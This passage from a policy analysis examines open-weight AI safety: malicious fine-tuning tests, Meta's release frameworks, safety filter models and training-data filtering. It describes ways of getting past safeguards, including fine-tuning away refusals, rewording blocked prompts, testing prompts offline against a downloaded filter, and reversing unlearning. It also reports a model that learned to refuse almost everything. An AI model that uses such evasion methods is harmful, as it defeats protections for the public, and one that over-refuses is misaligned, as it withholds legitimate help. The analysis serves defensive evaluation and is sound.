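The first claim becomes harder to defend as models become more capable, because the High level is supposed to stay fixed. The second can remain true for as long as other companies keep releasing comparable models. OpenAI used both, which makes its approach safer than a comparison with rivals alone. If it applies both to future releases, it would have to withhold any model that it could alter to reach High, even if many similar models were already available.

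The gpt-oss documents do not settle what OpenAI would do if a rival first published the weights of a model with High capability. OpenAI's own next model might then add almost nothing to the danger and still be High. OpenAI would keep the weights private if it gave priority to the High threshold, but could publish them if it gave priority to how little danger the model added.

This question has become more pressing, especially in hacking. Four months after gpt-oss came out, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI expected its upcoming models to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model "Critical" in cybersecurity for the company's first time. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to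 exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Astra is a closed model, and OpenAI added stronger safeguards before releasing it. But UK AISI estimates that the best open models are only months behind on hacking, which suggests that open models may soon have similar abilities. The institute does not use OpenAI's levels, so its estimate can't be used to predict exactly when an open model will become High or Critical. Still, the estimate makes o3, a model from early 2025, a poor guide to what an attacker could now build from downloaded weights.

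Wallace and colleagues expected this problem. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and developers would probably need new methods to keep releasing weights safely. They suggested making models harder to fine-tune for harmful tasks and strengthening society's defences against biological threats and cyberattacks. Making models harder to fine-tune has not worked well so far, judging by Hossain and colleagues' tests of models trained to resist tampering.

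### OpenAI's later open-weight models

Later in 2025 OpenAI released two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, they are fine-tuned versions of the original pair that classify text using a policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* links to the original study of malicious fine-tuning.

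That study is a reasonable starting point for judging the new models, because they came from the same weights and OpenAI trained them for a narrow task. An attacker would have little reason to prefer them to the original gpt-oss. The study would be much less useful for judging a stronger general-purpose model, which would need its own malicious fine-tuning test and a new comparison with current open models. OpenAI listed no open-weight model among its releases between September 22 and November 4, 2026.

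## Meta's release rules: judging the model an attacker could make

OpenAI trained a dangerous version of gpt-oss because it expected attackers to make one. In April 2026 Meta adopted a rule requiring a similar test before it releases a model's weights. It will train the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate the maximum capability an attacker could get from it. That October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, from a model family it had rated as potentially high risk without safeguards. In its announcement, Meta said the model had met its thresholds for release but did not mention testing a retrained copy.

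### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta published its first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025, in line with the commitments developers had made in Seoul the year before. The framework listed catastrophes Meta wanted to prevent, such as the spread of biological weapons, and described "threat scenarios" that could lead to each one (Meta, 2025). It rated a model by how much the model would help someone carry out a scenario. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026, uses the same method but has different instructions for each rating.

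| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop development" if the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk | "Develop with Mitigations" if further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
| High | "Do not release" if the model gives significant help towards a scenario | "Deploy with mitigations" if release could substantially contribute to a scenario |
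| Moderate (from 2026, "moderate or lower") | "Release" | "Deploy" |

Meta's rule on high-risk models changed less in practice between 2025 and 2026 than the apparent reversal suggests. In 2025 the rule was "Do not release", with an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate, at which point Meta could release the model. In 2026 Meta may release a high-risk model only after tests show that its safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". Under both versions, the decision depends on whether the safeguards work. That test is reasonable for a hosted model but much harder for an open-weight model to pass.

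*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a Meta blog post, calls the new version of the company's rules "more rigorous", and in some respects it is. Under the old standard, a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor. Under the new one, it need only "substantially contribute", which means being a material factor. A model that did much of the work on a group's weapon could meet the new standard even if the group had other ways to get that work done. The change matters most at the critical level, because Meta's 2025 rules already used a looser standard, "significant uplift", for high risk. In *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an online discussion of the 2025 rules, one commenter doubted that the two levels were really distinct.

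Meta also broadened one of its hacking scenarios. The 2025 version concerned a fully patched company network with the best available security, but the 2026 version covers networks with security typical of their kind, so a less capable model could meet it. Meta added loss of control over AI systems as a third area of risk.

In 2025 Meta counted an outcome only if nobody could already bring it about with existing tools and resources. Another participant in the online discussion called this a loophole, because those resources included existing AI models, so Meta could release a dangerous model if a similarly dangerous one was already available. In 2026 Meta changed the comparison to what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI", so another company's release of a dangerous model no longer removes an outcome from Meta's list. However, Meta still tests comparable models and includes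 their scores in its reports, and it still defines an "uplift study" as a comparison with people who can use existing AI models. Google and DeepSeek both give more weight than Meta to what is already public.

The other change is that the framework covers more models. The first version applied to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones. The second also covers any model likely to be as advanced as one that Meta has already found could, without safeguards, contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The rules can now apply to an open-weight model that is well behind the best closed models.

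### How Meta says it will test open weights

The 2025 framework promised to consider how people might enhance a model after release. The 2026 version is more specific. For a model whose weights Meta may release, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Meta prepares a test version, usually without safeguards, and gives it tools that an attacker could use. It may also fine-tune the model to stop refusing.
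2. It trains the model further in each dangerous subject, to "attempt to upper bound the capabilities".
3. It tests the result and rates the risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower.
4. If the rating is high or critical, it adds safeguards and tests them against attackers "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training".
5. It judges the remaining risk, decides whether to release the model, and publishes a report.

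Like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, the second step goes beyond removing refusals. Meta also takes this step when it lets customers fine-tune a closed model on its servers. For other closed models, Meta considers attackers who can only send requests, including those who use automated jailbreaks.

An upper bound is useful only if every real attacker's version falls below it, which requires Meta to train the model at least as well as an attacker would. OpenAI described an attacker with at least a million dollars for computing, which gives readers some idea of how hard it tried. Meta's framework sets no minimum for the money, data or time Meta will spend, so a much weaker attempt could satisfy its wording.

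Meta says only that it "may" also explore testing a model in combination with others, by splitting a task into parts. This could measure a danger that OpenAI left out, in which an attacker uses an altered open model only for what a closed one refuses.

In its hacking tests, Meta starts with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and lets the model make ten attempts at each. Meta rates the model moderate or lower if its success rate over ten attempts stays below 75% in every category. This limit is demanding, because a model with only a 13% chance of success on each attempt has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). For open-weight models, Meta also applies the limit to fine-tuned versions.

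A model that reaches 75% is provisionally high risk, and Meta will not release it in the planned form until Meta has run harder tests. These include attacks on a network of several machines with standard defences. Completing even one of the hardest tests without setting off an alarm, for example, would confirm the high rating.

A model confirmed as high risk then needs safeguards that will work where Meta plans to release it. For hacking, Meta lists filters, limits on the number of requests, abuse monitoring, identity checks and logs. An attacker who downloads the weights avoids all of these. The only remaining protection is whatever Meta has trained into the model or kept out of it, and the fourth step, taken literally, sets a strict rule that this protection must withstand more training.

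### What an 80% safety score leaves out

Meta's example of an acceptable score for biology uses BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each attack in a "typical adversarial attack portfolio". Meta may raise these minimums for more dangerous models.

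If the test had 200 requests, a model could pass while giving harmful answers to 40 of them without an attack and to 120 under each attack. An attacker who failed with one attack could try another. If three attacks worked independently, all three would fail on only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of the requests, which is about 13 of the 200. Real attacks tend to succeed on the same requests, so all three would probably fail on more than 13.

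Someone who retrains the model doesn't need these attacks. At the rates that Dombrowski and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-405B, the intact model would comply with 6 of the 200 requests, and a fine-tuned copy would comply with 160. Their questions were different from BioTIER's, but a BioTIER score for the intact model likewise doesn't show how a fine-tuned copy would respond.

One way to get evidence that covers a retrained copy is to test what it can do. Meta would remove the model's refusals, increase its biological skill as much as possible, and show that the altered model still could not substantially contribute to a weapon. If the altered model is weak enough, the lack of refusals matters much less. OpenAI relied mainly on this kind of evidence for gpt-oss.

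Meta could instead show that the refusals last. It would retrain the model in several ways, with different amounts of data and computing power, and run BioTIER again after each. It would also have to check that the altered copies were still capable, since an attacker gains little from a model that complies but has lost its knowledge of biology. To be useful, the results would have to include how much data and computing power it took to push the score below the mark. Outside testers should also try to remove the refusals, because a developer may not think of every method.

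Meta could include this in its existing criterion by counting fine-tuning as one of the attacks. Its general rule for open weights supports doing so, but the BioTIER example does not mention fine-tuning.

### Muse Spark on Meta's own servers

The first Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was available only through Meta AI, the company's chat service. In its safety report, Meta rated the model as high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards. The model scored well above human experts in biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also tested it on the practical obstacles to acquiring, making and using chemical and biological weapons, and compared it with three unnamed open-weight models.

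| Test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles to chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Obstacles to biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

One open model did about as well as Muse Spark, so anyone who could run that model already had access to some of this ability. This is consistent with the argument that releasing Muse Spark openly would add little. But it is also evidence that models at this level are dangerous, and under its new framework Meta no longer excludes an outcome on the grounds that another AI model could already bring it about.

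Meta lowered its rating to "moderate or lower" after adding refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' long-term behaviour. The deployed service gave safe responses to 98.0% of BioTIER requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours Meta, because it tested its own product with all its protections but tested the others through APIs, without any extra safeguards that their makers use in their own apps. Monitoring, one of the main reasons for the lower rating, works only on Meta's servers, and this limitation matters more for open weights.

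Meta wrote in the report that it had not considered malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would not have the weights. It did test a version without refusal training, which shows what the model could do if it never refused, but not what it might learn from more training. Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help a well-resourced group create a new biological weapon, saying it would do one when a later deployment required it. These limits were sensible for a model inside a chat service, but they mean the report can't justify releasing the weights.

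In July 2026 Meta let outside developers use Muse Spark 1.1 in their own software, again without releasing the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) keeps the high-risk rating for chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta also could not rule out that the model was high risk for hacking without safeguards. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the new version succeeded on the first attempt 92.9% of the time, up from 65.4%. On CyScenarioBench, a harder set, it scored only 0.5%, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.5.

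The intact model had become much harder to jailbreak, with the share of successful attacks on one test falling from 25.2% to 0.5%. Meta again tested a version without refusal training, and otherwise reused the method from its first report. It released the model with refusals and monitoring suited to the new service, and rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. As with the first version, this rating applied to a model that users could not change.

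### The release of Muse Spark Open

On October 15, 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta says it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta did not state in its announcement which version of Muse Spark the model came from. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) concludes that it is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. This is consistent with *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (Fortune, 2026), which reported in August that Meta planned to open version 1.2.

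Version 1.2 came after the model that Meta could not clear in either biology or hacking, and it is probably not so much weaker that its rating before safeguards fell to moderate. Lambert estimates that the additional safety training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by only one point. Someone who removed the model's refusals without damaging it would therefore get most of version 1.2's abilities.

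According to the model card, which Lambert quotes, the extra training should make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". This is an improvement for someone who runs the original weights without a filter, and it could stop a hostile user who has no technical skill. Meta does not claim in that passage that the training survives fine-tuning, and it recommends adding guardrails, as it did for the much smaller Glimmer. Retraining is one of the ordinary uses for which Meta released the weights. Its announcement encourages customers to train the model further for their own purposes and names the software to do it with.

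Meta explains the safety decision briefly in the announcement, saying that tests showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and that the model met the release thresholds in the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the third name in two years for Meta's rules. The announcement links to a separate post, *Developing capable models responsibly*, for the framework and the considerations that apply to open weights. The announcement itself does not explain how the rules differ from the April version or whether Meta still promises to train a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing its weights.

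Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results. It also promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the weights before the report came out. In the April framework, Meta had committed to publishing a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" of each frontier model, and to updating an existing report when a closed model became open. Even a short delay matters for open weights, because Meta cannot withdraw them if outsiders find a flaw in the testing.

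### What could justify opening the model

Under the April rules, Meta could defend the release if a retrained Muse Spark Open still posed only moderate risk. The earlier reports make this difficult but not impossible. Meta had said that it could not rule out high risk, which is weaker than saying the model would help someone build a weapon. A more realistic study, such as one measuring how much an altered copy helped novices with laboratory work, might show that the danger was lower than the question-and-answer tests suggested.

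Meta could also show that its new safety training survives an attacker's fine-tuning. This would matter well beyond this one model, because the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested mostly failed, though on much smaller models. A developer that had solved the problem would have good reason to publish the evidence.

The framework also lets Meta consider costs and practical barriers, including the computing power, materials and laboratories that an attacker would need. Retraining 816 billion parameters takes far more hardware than running them. But one person could pay for the retraining and share the result, which would run on the same two computers that Meta recommends. The need for materials and laboratories is a stronger barrier to making biological weapons than to hacking, which may require little more than the model and an internet connection.

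A fourth defence is that comparable models were already public. Lambert compares Muse Spark Open with four Chinese open-weight models, placing it above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. An attacker who wanted the most capable open model in October would probably have chosen GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. But Lambert also finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. If people who alter models share this preference, the release could add more risk than the ranking implies.

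Meta does not say in the announcement which of these reasons it relied on. The first two would directly address the concern about retraining, and both require results from an altered model. The strong safeguards Meta reports are not enough unless it measured them after someone had tried to train them away.

### Who decides what to open

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued for both caution and openness. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published in July 2025, he set out his aim of giving everyone a highly capable AI of their own. He also warned of "novel safety concerns" and said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* notes. Before that, Meta had routinely released the weights of its main Llama models.

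When Meta released Glimmer in August 2026, Zuckerberg emphasized openness. In a 6,500-word essay, "The Future is for Everyone", he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models were needed to compete with Chinese ones, Fortune reported. He also called on the US government to lower barriers to open models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Meta promised to release a version of Muse Spark "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, and did so about nine weeks later.

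The two statements are compatible if Meta opens most models and holds back the dangerous ones, but its releases don't show whether it chooses on that basis. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would open the weights. A few days before Muse Spark Open came out, Meta introduced its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. The Muse Spark Open announcement doesn't explain why Meta opened that model but not the other two. Safety could be a reason, since the strongest models are likely to be the most dangerous. Revenue could be another, since Meta can charge for access to a closed model that nobody else can host.

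Under the April framework, the decision belongs mainly to chief AI officer Alexandr Wang and the director of alignment and risk. They rate each model, judge the risk that remains after safeguards, and confirm changes to the framework. A release needs Wang's approval. Meta says its board of directors oversees product and regulatory compliance, but does not give the board a vote on individual releases or on the scores a model must reach.

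According to Lambert, Wang said publicly in August that Meta was preparing to open version 1.2. Two months later, the company announced that the model had met its thresholds. Meta may have finished much of the testing by August, but the executive who approves a model's release is under more pressure to find the results acceptable once he has promised to release it. Employees who think Meta has broken its own rules can report this anonymously, and Meta promises in the framework to protect them from retaliation. Their reports go to an internal governance team, the director of alignment and risk, and Wang.

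## Filter models: what they can and cannot protect

Meta, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI all publish filter models, which label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A business that runs an open-weight model can add a filter to its service to block many harmful requests, though the filter will miss some and block some harmless ones. Like other system-level safeguards, a filter does nothing against someone who runs the weights without it.

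### How Llama Guard works

Meta introduced its filter model in *Llama Guard* (2023). The latest version, Llama Guard 4, came out in April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. It has 12 billion parameters and runs on one graphics card. In Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the company explains how a deployer's program uses it:

1. The program sends Llama Guard the conversation, a list of hazard categories, and an instruction to judge only the last message. The standard list has 14 categories, including violent crimes, hate, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons.
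2. Llama Guard returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories that the message violates. The code for indiscriminate weapons, for example, is S9.
3. The program decides what to do with the label. It can block the message, send it to a person for review, log it or ignore it.

Llama Guard only produces the label, so it protects nobody unless the deployer's program acts on it.

A filter model can check the user's prompt, the main model's answer, or both. Checking the prompt stops a harmful request before the main model responds. If the filter checks only the answer, the main model can still respond safely to a harmful request, and the filter blocks the response only if it is harmful. In some of Meta's tests, checking prompts prevented more violations than checking answers but also caused more refusals, according to the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*.

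Meta lets deployers rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions to suit their product, but it trained the filter on its own categories, so a business that adds a new one should test how well it works. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety testing, lists every version of Llama Guard as lacking custom categories, but it may mean something different by "custom".

Llama Guard is itself a language model, and Meta warns that hostile text may mislead it. To catch such text, Meta offers a separate detector, Prompt Guard 2, which scores how likely a text is to be a jailbreak or a planted instruction. It reads only 512 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* reported that Meta also released LlamaFirewall, a tool that coordinates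 several such models.

### How often Llama Guard is right

A filter can fail by missing a harmful message or by flagging a harmless one. Its recall is the share of harmful messages it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Meta measured both on its own test set, using Llama Guard 4 to check answers.

| Type of content | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
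| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
| Prompts with one image | 41% | 9% |
| Prompts with several images | 61% | 9% |

By these figures, Llama Guard 4 misses almost a third of harmful answers in English and more than half in the other languages, which include French, Hindi and Thai. Meta averaged the results over 13 categories, weighted equally. One of them is indiscriminate weapons, the category closest to the severe dangers in developers' safety frameworks, but the Llama Guard card has no separate score for it.

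Outside tests of Llama Guard 4 gave results broadly similar to Meta's own. In *RealGuard* (2026), it caught 63.6% of harmful requests and 52.5% of harmful answers. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares fifteen filters, Llama Guard 4 missed between 16% and 69% of harmful content on three related test sets and wrongly flagged between 5% and 24% of harmless content. It missed the least on the set where it raised the most false alarms. Both papers promote competing filters, which is a reason for some caution.

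### Other filter designs

The other developers differ mainly in how much they let the deployer decide what counts as harmful. They often report test results as an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful. A filter that made no errors would score 100%.

Google built ShieldGemma from Gemma 2 in 2024, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes how a program sends the filter a question about one kind of harm at a time, such as whether a prompt seeks hate speech, and gets back a yes or no. The program can also use the filter's output to calculate the probability of a "yes". A children's site could then block anything above 0.2, while a forum for adults might block only what is above 0.8. The 9B version scored 82.8% on Google's own set of prompts. Google trained the filter mainly on synthetic examples in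 English and reported results for only four harms: sexual content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) covers images.

Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that some products would allow and others would not. To find such cases, Alibaba trained stricter and more lenient copies of the filter, then labelled as controversial the examples that the two kinds of copy classified differently. Deployers can treat controversial content as safe ("loose" mode) or unsafe ("strict" mode).

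The choice of mode has a large effect on the filter's score. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the 8B version scored 82.8% in loose mode and 68.9% in strict mode on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot. On Aegis, another test, it scored 76.0% in loose mode and 91.4% in strict mode. The better mode differed because the people who labelled the two tests used different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

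A second kind of Qwen3Guard checks an answer token by token while the model is still writing it. This helps when a service shows text as the model produces it, because the user could read the harmful part before a filter that needs the whole answer can flag it.

The first of Mistral's two current products, Mistral Moderation 2, runs on the company's servers and has been available since March 2026 (Mistral (2026)). It scores text in eleven categories, including jailbreaking and medical, financial and legal advice, and customers set the score at which to block text in each category. Mistral's guide to the service, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, gives no accuracy figures.

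The second, Shieldstral, is a 3B open-weight filter released in August 2026. The deployer writes a question in ordinary language, such as whether a message promotes violence, and gets back a score between 0 and 1. *Shieldstral* (2026) defines the score as

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where the two z values are the filter's raw scores for answering "yes" and "no". If they were 3 and 1, for example, s would be about 0.88. Anything above 0.5 counts as a violation by default.

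Mistral trained its filter model, Shieldstral, on pairs of examples with the same text but different questions. For example, a text about setting fire to a house where people are asleep gets "yes" for physical violence but "no" for a related category. This teaches the filter to judge the text by the category in the question, when it might otherwise flag anything unpleasant. Shieldstral scored 91.3% on Mistral's own test of this skill and averaged 84.9% on tests of text safety.

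OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets the deployer write a full policy. The filter reads the policy and the content together, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns its verdict and reasoning. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum could change its policy by editing a document, without training a new filter.

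OpenAI also tested the filter on several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger version was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for a similar tool that OpenAI uses internally (OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025)). OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform.

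The table compares the designs. The first three ToxicChat scores come from the Qwen team and the fourth from OpenAI.

| Filter | What the deployer can set | What the filter returns | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | List of categories | Safe or unsafe, with codes | 51.3% on ToxicChat |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Harm to check for and blocking threshold | Yes or no, with a probability | 69.4% on ToxicChat |
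| Qwen3Guard 8B | Strict or loose mode | Safe, controversial or unsafe | 82.8% on ToxicChat (loose) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Written policy | Verdict with reasoning | 79.9% on ToxicChat |
| Shieldstral 3B | Yes-or-no question and blocking threshold | Score from 0 to 1 | 84.9%, average of several tests |

The ranking is uncertain because filters' scores vary widely between evaluations. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Llama Guard 4 scored 26% on ToxicChat, about half of what the Qwen team found, perhaps because the two teams set it up differently. On the Qwen team's test of prompts in many languages, ShieldGemma 9B averaged 55.4% and Qwen3Guard 8B averaged 85.0%. But the two were almost level, at 86.0 and 87.1, in a different multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026). A deployer would learn more from trying two or three filters on a sample of its own traffic than from the ranking.

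Each filter also reflects what its developer considers harmful. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers false information about government actions and public figures. On Alibaba's own Chinese test of such prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 88.6% in strict mode and Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9%. A news service outside China might not consider the higher score an advantage.

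### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 chats, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its filter blocks 90% of the harmful chats and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 900 harmful chats and misses 100, and it also blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless chats.

The filter is right about most chats, but fewer than one in twenty of the chats it blocks are harmful (900 out of 20,880). Harmful chats are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless chats means the filter blocks far more harmless chats than harmful ones. The second column below shows the same calculation with the rates Meta published for Llama Guard 4 on English text.

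| | Invented filter | Llama Guard 4's published rates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chats stopped | 900 | 690 |
| Harmful chats missed | 100 | 310 |
| Harmless chats blocked | 19,980 | 109,890 |

Llama Guard 4 might block fewer harmless chats in practice than in testing, because test sets usually contain more borderline cases than everyday traffic, which is mostly requests for things like recipes or spreadsheet help. But a service that blocked anything close to one harmless chat in nine would lose users, and its managers would be tempted to loosen the filter or turn it off.

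A second check can reduce the number of harmless chats that are wrongly blocked. OpenAI uses small, fast filters to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, then has a slower reasoning model review it. Suppose that, in the invented example, such a reviewer confirmed 95% of the flagged harmful chats and cleared 90% of the flagged harmless ones. The service would still stop 855 harmful chats but would wrongly block only 1,998 harmless ones. The second check takes more computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, this kind of safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

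Now suppose someone downloads the same model and sends it the same 1,000 harmful requests on a private computer, without running the filter. The filter stops none of them, even if its recall is 100%.

### Why developers and critics can both be right

Developers present filters as a layer that deployers add to a finished product, as Meta does when it advises against running Glimmer on its own. Critics reply that anyone with the weights can leave the filter out. Casper and colleagues accept both points, calling external filters "very valuable to release alongside open-weight models" but "trivial" to disable for someone with access to the model. They therefore exclude filters from their list of 16 research problems specific to open-weight safety.

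Users of a chat service can't remove the deployer's filter, but anyone who has the model's weights can run it without one. A good filter can therefore make it reasonable to open a chat service to the public, but it can't make it safe to publish the weights of a model that would be dangerous without a filter. DeepSeek's risk-control system, for example, protected the company's own service but not downloaded copies of the model.

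The disagreement is real only when a developer treats filters as a reason to release a model's weights. Tests run with filters on, such as Meta's tests of Glimmer as a chatbot, can't support a decision to release the weights.

Even against hostile users, a filter works best as part of a larger system. A user whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. If each new wording had a 10% chance of getting through, a user who tried ten would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The deployer can make repeated attempts harder by watching for accounts that are blocked often and closing them.

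Publishing the filter weakens that defence somewhat. A hostile user can download it, test different wordings on their own computer until one passes, and send only that one to the service, so the deployer never sees the failed attempts. The deployer can make this testing less useful by keeping its policy and blocking threshold private, or by adding a second filter that it doesn't name.

Besides the two adversaries, a large group of people run models at home and mean no harm. A filter could protect them from a disturbing or dangerous answer, but it has to fit in their computer's memory. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, Llama Guard 4 would need about 24 GB, which is all the memory on the graphics card for which Meta designed the smallest version of Glimmer. The 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard would need a little over 1 GB.

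A smaller filter can miss less harmful content than a larger one. On one of the test sets in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 missed 32% of harmful content, compared with 38% for the larger Llama Guard 4. It wrongly flagged slightly more, 9% against 7%, but took about a quarter of the time. A developer could include such a small filter with a home model and turn it on by default. That would help most people who never change the settings, but it wouldn't stop anyone who wants to turn the filter off.

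Developers can also use a filter to train the model, which builds some of the filter's effect into the weights. The Qwen team rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, whenever Qwen3Guard rated its response safe. The share of safe responses to a set of harmful prompts rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but the model learned to refuse almost everything (96.6%). When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, 86.5% of responses were safe and the refusal rate was 5.3%. A model other than Qwen3Guard judged whether the responses were safe. The model trained with the combined reward needs no separate filter, but an attacker can try to remove this training by fine-tuning, as with any other training.

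### What hosting companies could add

Many businesses rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, which runs the weights on its own machines. The host can filter every request and answer, and its customers can't remove the filter. Few people can run the largest open models at home, so filters at the main hosts could cover much of the public's access to them.

In the examples available, the host leaves the choice of safeguards to the customer. NVIDIA tells deployers of Glimmer to "add appropriate guardrails" (NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*). It also offers Llama Guard 4 as a separate model and asks developers to make sure it meets their industry's needs.

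Mistral makes filtering easier by letting customers switch it on with a few lines in each request. The service then refuses any prompt that scores above the customer's limits. These guardrails check only prompts, so a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question would get through unless the customer checked answers separately. Customers can also have the service block requests if the filter fails. But they can turn off any category or leave the guardrails out. Mistral describes no compulsory filter in its guide, though it may watch for abuse in other ways.

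Optional filters help an honest business protect itself from its users, but they do little about a hostile customer, who won't switch them on. To stop such a customer, a host would need its own compulsory filter, at least for the most severe harms, where few legitimate products would need an exception. The customer could then look for a more permissive host, or rent servers and install the weights there. Both take more effort than opening an account, and the second also takes some technical skill, so a compulsory filter would still deter some people.

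### How many deployers use a filter

There seem to be no public figures on how widely filter models are used. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes filters such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as "widely adopted" but gives no numbers. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have difficulty learning how people use open-weight models at all, because people run them on so many separate machines.

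Model developers also have little way of knowing whether a filter is in use. OpenAI says it does not receive the data that people send to copies of gpt-oss on their own machines, so it can't tell whether those copies run with a filter. It also lets developers who use gpt-oss-safeguard decide "how, if at all" to use its verdicts. Shieldstral is "self-hosted only", according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so Mistral has no service through which to monitor its use.

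Download counts are a poor measure of how often deployers use filters, because one downloaded filter may screen millions of chats and another may sit unused on a researcher's laptop. Hosting companies could provide better evidence. Mistral's service returns the result of each guardrail with the model's answer, so the company should be able to calculate what share of requests use one. If Mistral and other hosts published that share, researchers could judge how often deployers follow the advice developers have given them since 2023.

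## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes documents that contain dangerous knowledge before training the model. Unlike a filter model, this affects every downloaded copy. In published experiments, it has withstood a far greater amount of hostile retraining than defences added after training. However, someone who has suitable documents could undo it on a model with 6.9 billion parameters for less than $100 in computing. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but it has published too little to show how well the filtering worked.

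### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Dombrowski and colleagues were able to remove the refusals from Llama-3.1-405B with a small set of examples, because the model already contained the biological knowledge and they only had to train it to answer.

Filtering lowers the accuracy term in their formula, accuracy × compliance. Suppose a filter cut a model's accuracy on four-option questions to 25%, the level expected from guessing. An attacker who raised its compliance to 80% would get a score of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, compared with 0.68 for Llama-3.1-405B. To raise the score further, the attacker would have to teach the model the missing subject, which requires documents as well as computing power.

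Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Attackers can usually reverse unlearning within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, because much of the knowledge is still in the model.

### A filtering pipeline, step by step

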